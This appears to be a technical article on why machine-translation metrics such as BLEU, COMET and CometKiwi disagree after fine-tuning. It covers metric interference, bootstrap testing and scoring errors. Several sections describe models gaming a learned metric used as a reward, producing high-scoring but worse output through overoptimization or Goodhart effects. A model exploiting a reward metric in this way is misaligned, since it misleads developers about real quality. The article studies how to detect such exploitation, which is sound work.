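# When evaluation metrics disagree after fine-tuning: real improvement or exploitation of one metric

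## The three kinds of metric and how training comes to depend on them

Automatic metrics are programs that score machine-written text, mostly translations and summaries, so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read every output. Teams usually report several metrics, and after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task) the scores sometimes move in opposite directions. Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model to translate German into English and tests it on the same thousand sentences before and after. BLEU falls by two points, while COMET rises by 0.01 and CometKiwi by 0.02, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

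We cannot yet conclude that the translations improved or that they got worse, because the pattern fits several explanations. The model may now translate more freely and better, using words that the human translator of the test set didn't choose. It may be exploiting a metric, so that the score rises because of the metric's errors while quality as people judge it stays flat or falls. Or readers may be unable to tell its new translations from the old ones. Which explanation is most likely depends on how each metric produces its score and on whether the team used any of the three metrics while building the model.

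### Counting overlap with a reference

BLEU is a lexical metric that compares the words in an output with those in a human-written reference translation. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of word runs in the output that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

Two systems translate the German sentence "Der letzte Zug nach Bern fährt heute nicht", for which the reference is "The last train to Bern is not running today". One writes "The last train to Bern has been cancelled today", which is correct. The other writes "The last train to Bern is now running today", which reverses the meaning. The wrong translation gets a BLEU score of 66 out of 100, from four shares of 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, while the correct one gets 47, from shares of 6/9, 4/8, 3/7 and 2/6.

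chrF does the same kind of counting with runs of up to six characters, and also takes into account how much of the reference the output covers. It makes matters worse here, since "now" and "not" differ by one letter: 89 for the wrong sentence, 55 for the right one. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word fragments, which suits languages that don't put spaces between words. ROUGE, the usual lexical metric for summaries, counts how much of a reference summary's wording turns up in the output.

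A single sentence is an unfair test because developers use these metrics on whole test sets, where accidents of wording partly cancel. These accidents stop cancelling when fine-tuning shifts the style of every output away from that of the references, or when the references are poor. With lexical metrics, anyone can look up which strings changed the score, an advantage that *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) pointed out and that trained metrics lack.

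### Predicting what a rater would say

COMET is a reference-based neural metric. A pretrained multilingual network, the encoder, turns the source sentence, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A smaller network, the regression head, turns those lists into one score. The developers trained both networks on translations that people had rated, adjusting them until the scores came close to the ratings. COMET-22, a version still in wide use, has XLM-RoBERTa as its encoder and was trained on ratings mostly from the 2017 to 2019 rounds of WMT (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). WMT is the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which tests both translation systems and metrics.

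Such a metric can credit "cancelled" as a match for "not running", which a count of shared words cannot do. But its formula doesn't guarantee a penalty for "now". Whether the score drops depends on the metric's training data, which consisted of ordinary system outputs. On text unlike those outputs, the scores become odd. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, submitted a file of empty lines to COMET-22 as English-to-German translations and got an average score of 0.335, against 0.837 for a real system. Supplying Ukrainian text where the task called for Russian lowered the score only from 0.853 to 0.797.

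CometKiwi scores the output using only the source text, an approach called reference-free evaluation or quality estimation. It can therefore be used on most of the world's text, which has no reference translation, but it lacks the one input that showed what a correct answer looks like. As a result, it may give too high a score to fluent text that isn't a translation. For German to English, Zouhar and colleagues found that CometKiwi gave well-written but unrelated English sentences an average of 0.447 and empty lines 0.537, compared with 0.794 for real translations. Eight of 550 real translations scored below an empty line for the same source. CometKiwi also receives no information about which language the user wanted.

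CometKiwi was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22, so the two metrics' scores can be wrong on the same outputs and in the same direction. When both rise together, as in the opening example, they are not two independent pieces of evidence.

Several other trained metrics recur in the literature:

- BLEURT encodes the output together with the reference and leaves the source out.
- MetricX predicts an error score, so lower is better. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built the 2025 version on Google's open language model Gemma 3, and it runs with or without a reference.
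- xCOMET marks the stretches of text it classes as errors, along with an overall score, and can work from the source, the reference or both.

Since about 2023, developers have also prompted general-purpose language models to grade translations, with no training on ratings. These LLM judges usually work without a reference.

Evidence from WMT25 suggests that lexical metrics can be worse than neural ones at detecting severe failures, although Zouhar and colleagues recommend BLEU or chrF as a check for outputs in the wrong language. Some WMT25 systems wrote Serbian in the Latin script when the task asked for Cyrillic, and raters gave many of these outputs under 10 points out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified such failures, using a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. On Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, CometKiwi 55%, COMET 42% and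 chrF 17%.

### The human ratings that serve as the standard

A metric is called accurate when it agrees with human ratings, which can be collected in several ways. In direct assessment, a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. This is quick, and it has produced most of the data behind COMET and related metrics. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the rater marks each error, names its type and calls it minor or major. The translation usually loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Error span annotation (ESA) combines parts of both methods. The rater marks errors and their severity without naming types, then scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 is labelled "flawed" and 66 "good".

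In 2026 WMT switched to contrastive ESA, in which a rater judges several translations of the same text at once. Garland and Berger, who entered a metric that year, noted in *Pterodactyl* (2026) that nobody could know beforehand how the change would affect the ratings.

The choice of protocol can change how systems rank. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared system rankings under several protocols and found them inconsistent. Individual raters also differ from one another. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) had ten annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation among the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points, so even a metric that reproduced one rater's scores perfectly would differ from another's.

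### How well current metrics track the raters

In 2021 Kocmi and colleagues compared metrics with human judgments on 3,344 pairs of translation systems. COMET ranked the two systems in the same order as the human raters in 83.4% of pairs, and BLEU did so in 74.6%. They advised researchers to stop using BLEU, and this seemed to settle the question for a while. By that standard, the team in the opening example could disregard its lost BLEU points.

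The two latest WMT evaluations make that harder. The table shows how well metrics agree with raters when ranking whole systems and when scoring single outputs. Higher is better. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues and are averages over 14 language pairs. The 2026 figures cover eight translation directions and come from the official findings, which the Hunyuan team reprints. The two years used different formulas, so figures can only be compared within a column.

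| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, single outputs | 2026, systems | 2026, single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

In both years, plain character counting ranked systems better than COMET did, and CometKiwi came well behind. In 2025 the organizers included a control metric that scores the output without the source or a reference, so it cannot detect whether the output is a translation. It scored 0.572 on ranking systems, above CometKiwi's 0.526.

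Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the lexical metrics surprising and don't claim to explain it. The 2025 source texts were deliberately hard, the segments were whole paragraphs, and the languages were more varied than before. Part of COMET's shortfall also came from metric interference, because some competing systems had used COMET or a closely related metric in training.

chrF is not the most reliable metric everywhere, either. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found the older ordering intact, with MetricX and COMET agreeing best with raters, chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts short word sequences) agreeing less, and BLEU close to random for Spanish-to-Esperanto translation. The learned metrics agreed best even though their fine-tuning data contained no Esperanto. The ordering seems to depend on the languages, texts and systems being compared, so a team should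 look for evidence close to its own case.

LLM judges made the clearest advance between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 they ranked systems well but scored single outputs badly; by 2026 the best of them led at both tasks. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters track human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics do.

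The older trained metrics are still weak at judging single outputs. *In the Blind* (2026) tested how well MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET predict which of two WMT25 translations people preferred. All three were right 56 to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. xCOMET also marked about nine times as many error spans as a human rater did, and classed errors as major or critical when people had called them minor.

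Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for 80% confidence that raters would also find a significant difference. The cutoffs are 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 0.048 for CometKiwi. All three changes in the opening example (2 points, 0.01 and 0.02) fall short. They are still larger than resampling noise would normally produce, since differences of 0.87, 0.0041 and 0.0046 are enough for 80% confidence that the metric's own score difference is statistically significant. So the fine-tuning probably did change all three scores, but readers might not notice any difference. The cutoffs come from many languages pooled together and from comparisons of separately built systems, not of one model before and after training, so they give a sense of scale but can't replace a significance test on the team's own data.

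### How a metric gets into the training

Developers use metrics to build models as well as to measure them. Any step that favours outputs because they score highly on a metric puts optimization pressure on the model, and the metric used in that step is the optimized metric. A held-out metric is one that developers did not use in any step of training, selection or decoding. Several kinds of step can create optimization pressure, and a single project may use most of them.

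**Data filtering** comes first. A team scores a large pool of sentence pairs, typically with a reference-free metric, and discards those below a cutoff. Training itself doesn't use the metric, but the model learns to imitate text that scored well on it.

In **preference tuning**, the model produces several outputs for each source, and metric scores are used to label one as better and another as worse. Training then raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. The method originally used human preferences, which the metric scores replace here.

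**Reinforcement learning** uses the metric's score as a reward. The model writes an output, receives its score, and becomes slightly more likely to write high-scoring text. This repeats over many thousands of rounds, and the model keeps producing new kinds of text, so its outputs can become unlike any of the rated examples the metric relies on. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the early rewards for text generation were lexical metrics, and that models learned to score well on them with text that wasn't fluent. Neural metrics were also used first for measurement and then for training. Researchers introduced BLEURT in 2020, validated it at WMT, and were testing it as a reward by 2021.

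**Best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding** leave the model's weights alone and act when it writes. Best-of-n generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, usually from a reference-free metric. MBR decoding lets a reference-based metric do the choosing by treating the other candidates as stand-in references. From a set of candidates $C$ and a metric $m$, it keeps

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} m(y, y'),$$

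the candidate that the metric finds most similar to the rest.

**Checkpoint selection** is the easiest way for training to depend on a metric without anyone noticing. The team saves copies of the model at intervals during training and keeps the one with the best score on a validation set. This optimizes the metric only mildly, since there may be only a few dozen copies to choose from. But if the team used COMET to choose, COMET is an optimized metric, even if the training objective never involved it.

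Goodhart's law, a maxim that Gehrmann applies to metrics and rewards alike, holds that once a measure becomes a target it stops being a good measure. A toy model shows the mechanism. Write the score of an output as its quality plus the metric's error, $s = q + e$, and let the two vary independently and normally. If a team keeps outputs that score $\Delta$ above average, the expected gain in quality is only

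$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\Delta,$$

and the rest of $\Delta$ is error that the selection picked up along the way. The fraction equals the square of the correlation between score and quality. With CometKiwi's 0.426 for single outputs in 2026, that makes a bit under a fifth. (The true share is probably higher, since noise in the human ratings pulls the correlation down.)

In this model quality still rises, but by much less than the score. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the errors depend on quality, so that some outputs are bad in a way the metric rewards, and training finds those outputs. Reinforcement learning is more likely to find them than choosing among twenty checkpoints is, because it searches far more widely for high-scoring outputs.

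## How much disagreement to expect when nothing is being exploited

When a team selects outputs by one metric, the other metrics usually rise less, and one may fall even though the outputs have improved. The size of the gap depends on how the metrics' errors relate to each other. Adding a second and third metric to the toy model shows this.

### What selecting on one metric does to the others

We can model an output's score on metric A as $Q + a$, where $Q$ is the output's quality and $a$ is the metric's error. Across the candidate translations of one sentence, $Q$ and $a$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The team generates eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest A score.

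Metric A has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidate beats the average one by about 2.01 points on A. Quality and error contribute equally to A's variance, so on average about 1.01 points of that gain come from higher quality and the rest comes from lucky error.

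Now the team scores the chosen candidates with metric B, whose error also has variance 1 but is independent of $a$. B rises by 1.01, which is exactly the gain in quality, though it looks disappointing next to A's 2.01. If B's error instead had a covariance of 0.5 with $a$, perhaps because both metrics were trained on similar ratings, B would rise by 1.51 and overstate the gain by about half.

Metric C's error is larger, with a standard deviation of 2, and has a correlation of −0.6 with $a$. The negative correlation could arise if A scores free paraphrase too high and C scores it too low. C falls by 0.2, even though quality rises by the same 1.01 as before.

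All of these numbers follow from one rule. Split B into a part proportional to A and a remainder $r$:

$$B = \beta A + r, \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}.$$

This value of $\beta$ leaves the remainder uncorrelated with A, and for jointly normal variables that makes the two independent. The team looked only at A when it chose, so the average remainder doesn't change, and

$$\Delta B = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}\,\Delta A.$$

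The covariance of A with another metric is the variance of quality plus the covariance of the two errors. For C, this is 1 + (−0.6 × 1 × 2) = −0.2.

| | Covariance with A | Correlation with A | Change when A rises 2.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 0.71 | +1.01 |
| B, independent error | 1 | 0.50 | +1.01 |
| B, related error | 1.5 | 0.75 | +1.51 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.06 | −0.20 |

The rule assumes joint normality, so the expected B score is a linear function of the A score, even at very high A scores. It also assumes that selection stays within the existing range of outputs, so the covariances from before selection still apply. Choosing among a few candidates or checkpoints fits these assumptions well, but a long reinforcement learning run does not.

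Within those limits, a team should expect held-out metrics to rise less than the optimized one, and the shortfall is not a sign of exploitation. Even a fall doesn't prove exploitation, as C shows. Agreement between metrics doesn't prove improvement either. If all eight candidates are equally good, choosing among them can't raise $Q$, yet A still rises by 1.42 and the B with the related error by 0.71. The selection favors outputs with a shared error, a mistake that both metrics make on the same outputs.

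### How closely real metrics move together

When both metrics are measured in standard deviations, B moves by A's movement times the correlation between them. The relevant correlation is across different translations of the same source, because those are what a team chooses between.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured these correlations on an English-to-Chinese test set. COMET and BLEURT correlated at 0.75, BLEU and BLEURT at 0.65, COMET and CometKiwi at 0.56, and CometKiwi and BLEU at 0.34. The values assumed for B are therefore realistic. No pair had a negative correlation like C's. Given the 0.34 correlation, a team that selected by CometKiwi should see BLEU rise about a third as much as CometKiwi, measured in standard deviations.

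An older measurement is less reassuring. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), which trained translation models on BLEURT scores, reported a weak correlation between how BLEU and BLEURT ordered the four best candidates for a sentence. It used Kendall's tau, the share of candidate pairs that both metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is usually lower than the measure Pombal and colleagues used, but the similarity of the candidates probably explains more of the gap. One model's four best translations of a sentence tend to differ by only a word or two and be close in quality, which gives the metrics little to agree on. Tuning a strong model means choosing among candidates like these, so C may be less far-fetched than the larger correlations suggest. A team can check this for its own model by scoring a few hundred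 sets of candidates with each metric before training.

The toy model's correlation of 0.71 between A and quality is probably too high. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics with MQM ratings for English to German. Among translations of the same source, COMET correlated with the ratings at 0.46, CometKiwi at 0.41, BLEU at 0.30 and chrF at 0.27. With a correlation of 0.46, choosing the best of eight by COMET would raise quality by 0.66 standard deviations instead of 1.01. Among translations without major errors, which made up more than half of every data set in the study, COMET's correlation dropped to 0.20, which would reduce the gain to 0.29. As before, the true gains are probably somewhat larger because the ratings are noisy.

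These two sets of figures also give a rough check on whether the metrics' errors are independent. If they were, the correlation between two metrics would equal the product of their correlations with quality. For COMET and BLEU, the product is 0.14, and the measured correlation is nearly five times as large. For CometKiwi and BLEU, the measured correlation is less than three times the product. The language pairs differ, and noisy ratings raise both ratios, but the noise should raise them by the same factor. The higher ratio for COMET and BLEU therefore suggests that they share some error, probably because both compare the output with the same reference.

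The rule compares the chosen candidate with the average candidate, but in published results teams usually compare it with greedy output, the text a model writes when it always takes the most probable next word. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per sentence and chose among them by MBR decoding. With COMET as the metric, BLEU fell from 44.5 for greedy output to 40.2, despite the positive correlation between the two metrics. Even with BLEU as the metric, the BLEU score was only 44.3. The sampled candidates seem to have started from a lower BLEU score than the greedy output, so part of the fall probably came from the sampling and not from COMET. A randomly chosen candidate from the same pool would have been a fairer baseline.

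### When training leaves the tested range

The rule describes outputs similar to those used to measure the correlations. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a metric can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each produces a different kind of disagreement.

The toy model describes the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which affects every inexact metric. The resulting disagreement is mild and predictable. Both quality and the held-out metrics rise, the latter by the fraction that the rule gives.

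In the extremal form, selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, compares the step from regressional to extremal with the step from interpolation to extrapolation. The break can be sudden and therefore hard to anticipate. Two metrics may rise in the usual proportion for most of a training run, and then the held-out one may flatten or fall while the optimized one keeps rising. If both were trained on similar data, they may become inaccurate at the same point without disagreeing.

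Unfamiliar text can cause such failures with no training at all. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared several models on two West African languages. For Fongbe, Qwen2.5-7B came last on every lexical metric, with a BLEU score of 0.53 out of 100, and the study excluded it from the human evaluation because its output was so poor. Yet it got the highest COMET score of any system. Nobody had tuned the model on COMET, but the metric had little basis for scoring Fongbe. For Hausa, Claude scored highest on every automatic metric, while the human raters preferred GPT-4o.

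A change of alphabet can do similar damage. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) took translations into Indian languages, rewrote them in Latin letters and scored them again. The share of variation in human ratings that COMET accounted for fell from 0.42 to 0.21 for Malayalam and from 0.40 to 0.06 for Tamil. All six metrics in the study were compared with the same ratings, and the decline was larger the more a metric depended on an encoder that splits words into fragments. This suggests that the encoder caused at least part of the decline, although the ratings were of the original versions and the rewritten text may really have been worse. Some outputs gained COMET points from the change of script, including one that raters had judged entirely inadequate. A fine-tuned model that starts writing in another script or register could therefore change its COMET score for reasons unrelated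 to meaning.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how much harm heavy optimization does depends on the tail of the distribution of the metric's errors. The paper separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the errors have a long tail, where huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

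A crude version of a long tail shows why. In this example, metric A gives one output in a thousand 20 extra points regardless of its quality. With eight candidates, such an output almost never appears, and quality rises by 1.0 as before. With 100 candidates, quality rises by 1.6 on average. With 1,000 candidates, at least one such output appears 63% of the time and is selected, so the average gain in quality drops back to about 1.0, while the average A score rises from 5 with 100 candidates to nearly 15. This is overoptimization, the stage at which the optimized metric is still rising but quality has begun to fall. A held-out metric without the flaw would fall along with quality, so its disagreement with A would be a correct warning.

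The causal form arises when training changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experiment on language models tuned to a learned score, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned metric may score longer answers higher, and tuning on it then produces longer answers that are no better. The score curves would look much like those from regressional noise. All the metrics that reward length would rise together, and a metric unaffected by length would stay flat. To tell the two apart, a team has to hold the feature fixed, for instance by comparing only outputs of similar length.

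Training can also weaken correlations that were measured beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher teaches general test-taking skills, scores may rise on both tests, but the correlation between them will probably weaken. Similarly, the correlation between COMET and BLEU before fine-tuning may not hold for the fine-tuned model.

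The adversarial form needs a second party with its own aims, such as a competition entrant who knows which metrics will decide the ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the WMT organizers based on automatic metrics, warned that its ranking might favour entries that had used quality estimation or MBR decoding to choose their outputs. Entrants can use these methods in good faith to get better translations. The sign to look for is an entry that ranks high on the announced metrics but lower with human raters or on a metric that nobody expected. The 2022 experiment is no guide here because its models were too weak to manipulate their score deliberately.

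### Putting score differences on one scale

Unlike the toy metrics, real metrics don't all measure quality in the same units. Papers often multiply COMET scores by 100, so a "point" is 0.01 on the original scale, but a point of COMET still isn't comparable to a point of BLEU.

The simplest remedy is to divide each metric's differences by their spread. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) does this with the drops in score caused by planting errors in translations. Standardizing is enough for applying the selection rule, but it doesn't show which metric to believe. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) object in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* that metrics differ in accuracy as well as range, so no rescaling can make them equivalent.

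They instead asked how often people agree with a score difference of a given size, using 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had rated. For each size, they took the 300 pairs with the nearest differences and counted how often the raters also favoured the higher-scoring system. They then fitted a smooth curve for each metric. The table gives the difference in points for each level of agreement, where 50% is chance.

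| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The program *MT-Thresholds*, available on PyPI, does the conversion for any difference; for one point of BLEU it gives 64%. In the opening example, BLEU fell by 2 points, COMET rose by 1 and CometKiwi rose by 2. The curves give 77% for the fall in BLEU as a sign that the translations got worse. As signs that they improved, the rise in COMET gets a little over 90% and the rise in CometKiwi more than 95%. Based on these numbers, the team would conclude that the model is better.

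That conclusion is premature, partly because the curves are old and almost none of the systems behind them were large language models. The WMT25 cutoffs for 80% confidence should all be higher than the 2024 ones, because they require raters to find a significant difference, not just prefer the same system as the metric. But BLEU's cutoff is only 1.3 times its 2024 figure, while COMET's is three times and CometKiwi's nine times as large. With the newer cutoffs, much of the neural metrics' apparent advantage in the opening example disappears.

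How often raters agree with a metric difference also depends on how the two systems are related. When one system was an improved version of the other, raters agreed with a two-point BLEU difference about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems. CometKiwi was much less sensitive to this. A fine-tuned model and its starting point seem to be a related pair, which would make the lost BLEU points more worrying. But if fine-tuning changed the style of every sentence, they may behave more like unrelated systems. Computing BLEU between the old and new outputs, without a reference, gives an idea of which case applies.

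The mapping fails altogether for an optimized metric. An ordinary system scores too high on some sentences and too low on others, and over a thousand sentences much of this error cancels. Selection always keeps the candidate whose error raises its score, so the errors all inflate the result and don't cancel. In the toy model, metric A overstates the gain by about one point, whether the test set has a hundred sentences or a million.

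Kocmi and colleagues warn that scores may be inflated when the same metric is used for training and evaluation. Results from Pombal and colleagues give an idea of how much. Their COMET-based MBR decoding for English to Chinese raised COMET by 1.2 points, and the 2024 curve implies that people would agree with COMET about a gain that size more than 90% of the time. Among outputs whose chrF score hadn't changed, COMET was still almost 2 points higher on average, which would correspond to about 95% agreement. They conclude that scores can't be read this way once the metric has shaped the outputs. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a held-out metric whose errors overlap with those of the optimized one.

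Readers may also not notice a gain on a lexical metric. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) trained translation models with reference-free rewards and had people compare their outputs with the baseline's. The Bengali translations gained 1.98 points of chrF++, which would mean more than 80% agreement on the 2024 curve for plain chrF, yet the raters slightly preferred the baseline. The comparison used at most 50 sentences per language, so this slight preference could easily be chance, and the result is as consistent with no noticeable difference as with harm.

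### Testing whether a difference is noise

Before explaining a disagreement, a team should check that each score really moved. The usual tool is the paired bootstrap, which estimates how much the difference would vary on other test sets of the same kind:

1. Score the old and the new model's outputs on the same sentences.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from those sentences, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
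3. Compute the difference between the two models on the drawn sentences.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval, and if it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The test is paired because each draw takes both models' outputs for the same sentences, so a draw with many hard sentences lowers both scores and barely affects the difference between them. BLEU pools word counts over the whole test set rather than averaging sentence scores, so the team has to recompute it from the pooled counts of each draw.

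Suppose COMET rose by an average of 0.01 over 1,000 sentences, and the differences for single sentences have a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is 0.06/√1000, or 0.0019, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.014. The rise is unlikely to be due to the choice of test sentences.

A difference that passes the bootstrap test may still be too small to matter. With 4,000 sentences, a rise of 0.002 would pass, although on the 2024 curve raters would agree with it only about 61% of the time. When Kocmi and colleagues drew larger and larger samples from WMT data, the size of the difference hardly changed beyond about 500 sentences, but the p-value kept shrinking. The bootstrap also can't detect exploitation, because a metric's errors can raise a score just as consistently as better translations do. And it treats both models as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much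 the scores would change if the team repeated the fine-tuning with another random seed.

The team can use the same draws to test whether the disagreement is real, by counting how often BLEU falls while COMET rises. If that happens in 990 draws out of 1,000, the two metrics do move in opposite directions on this kind of text. If it happens in 600, the disagreement may be sampling noise.

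## Finding out which metrics influenced the model

If the metrics still disagree after bootstrap resampling, the most useful clue to the cause is which metrics the team used while building the model. The team can find out by listing every step in which someone used a metric to choose training data, preference pairs, checkpoints or outputs. Before making the list, the team should check that the scores are correct, because faulty scoring can make metrics disagree about translations that haven't changed.

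### Ruling out faulty scoring

A COMET score depends on the version of the software package that runs the model, as well as on the model itself. Zouhar and colleagues scored one system's WMT23 translations with the same COMET-22 model under two versions of the package. For English to German, version 1.1.2 gave 0.796 and version 2.2.2 gave 0.837. For English to Chinese, the old version gave the higher score, 0.911 against 0.862. The standard install command fetches the old version on a machine with Python 3.7. If a team scores its baseline on one machine and its fine-tuned model on another, a difference in package version alone could raise or lower the score by four times the COMET gain in the opening example.

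Numerical precision matters less, except when COMET-22 runs with 8-bit integers on a CPU. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers left the average scores the same to three decimals. With 8-bit integers, the English-to-German average rose from 0.822 to 0.852, and the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as the raters fell from 88.5% to 38.5%.

Averages can also hide completely broken outputs. Suppose a fine-tuned German-to-English model returns nothing for 2% of the sentences. Given the average scores Zouhar and colleagues found for empty lines, this would lower its average score by 0.010 on COMET and 0.005 on CometKiwi, and a small gain on the other sentences would hide the drop. Scoring empty outputs as zero, as Zouhar and colleagues recommend, makes the drops 0.017 and 0.016. They also recommend giving a zero to outputs in the wrong language, which a language identification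 program can find.

Newer metrics have not removed the problem. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, tested several of them on deliberately bad translations. Good translations into the wrong language got an average of 68% from COMET-22, 83% from CometKiwi and 86% from xCOMET, while MetricX-24 deducted only about 3 of a possible 25 points. Untranslated copies of the source got 82% from xCOMET. Because all four metrics share the wrong-language error, a model that starts drifting into another language may still score well on all of them. The largest version of Remedy-R, a metric that writes an analysis before it gives a score, did much better. The smallest version, working without a reference, still gave the untranslated copies 90%.

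Output length is also worth checking. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) gives input limits of 512 tokens (words or word fragments) for COMET and 1,024 for the version of MetricX available at the time. If fine-tuning makes the outputs longer, part of the text may no longer count towards these scores, although BLEU still counts all of it. The 2025 MetricX should be less affected because Juraska and colleagues built it on a model that accepts far longer inputs.

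For poorly covered languages, the spread of a metric's scores helps show whether it can distinguish better systems from worse ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, COMET scores for Fongbe varied by only 0.076 across all systems, about half the range for Hausa. When COMET gives nearly the same score to systems of obviously different quality, a small disagreement with BLEU means little.

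The simplest precaution is to score both models in one run on one installation and write down the settings. Published scores are a poor substitute for rescoring, because at least 12% of the papers that Zouhar and colleagues checked reported COMET scores without naming the COMET model. Their program *sacreCOMET* records the Python version, package version, precision and model in one line.

### What to put in the inventory

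Pombal and colleagues define metric interference as the use of the same or a related metric both to shape a model's outputs and to evaluate them. Normally a metric $\mathcal{M}$ takes a source text $x$, the model's output $h(x)$ and a reference $r$, and returns an estimate of quality:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r).$$

Under interference, the output itself depends on a metric $\mathcal{M}'$:

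$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \mathcal{M}'), r).$$

The interfering metric $\mathcal{M}'$ may be the evaluation metric $\mathcal{M}$ itself or one that tends to make the same mistakes. Interference is direct if someone uses $\mathcal{M}'$ to choose among finished outputs, as in best-of-n or MBR decoding. It is indirect if $\mathcal{M}'$ influences the model's weights $\theta$, so the output is $h(x; \theta(\mathcal{M}'))$. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more than indirect interference.

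The indirect kind is easier to miss, since it may have happened months earlier or in another organization. For each step, the team should write down the metric, its exact version and whether it had a reference:

- **Training data.** Which metric did the team use to filter the sentence pairs, and had the publisher of the corpus already filtered them?
- **Distilled outputs**, which a larger model writes for a smaller one to imitate. Did the larger model use MBR decoding, or did its developers tune it on a metric?
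- **Preference pairs.** Did people decide which output was better, or did a metric?
- **Rewards.** If the reward combines several scores, every one of them belongs in the inventory.
- **Checkpoint choice.** Which score decided between checkpoints, learning rates and abandoned runs?
- **Decoding.** Does the finished system generate several candidates, and how does it choose?

If the base model's developers optimized it for a metric, its score on that metric will be inflated both before and after fine-tuning, so part of the inflation cancels out when the two scores are compared. The rest can make the comparison misleading. For example, if the developers tuned the base model on COMET and the team then fine-tunes it on ordinary human translations, its COMET score may fall simply because it loses some of that inflation.

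### How far filtering and decoding move the scores

To measure indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by highest score on a reference-free metric. These are the results for English to Chinese. Neural scores on a 0-to-1 scale are multiplied by 100, and lower is better for MetricX.

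| How they chose the data | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET, no reference | MetricX, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.36 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

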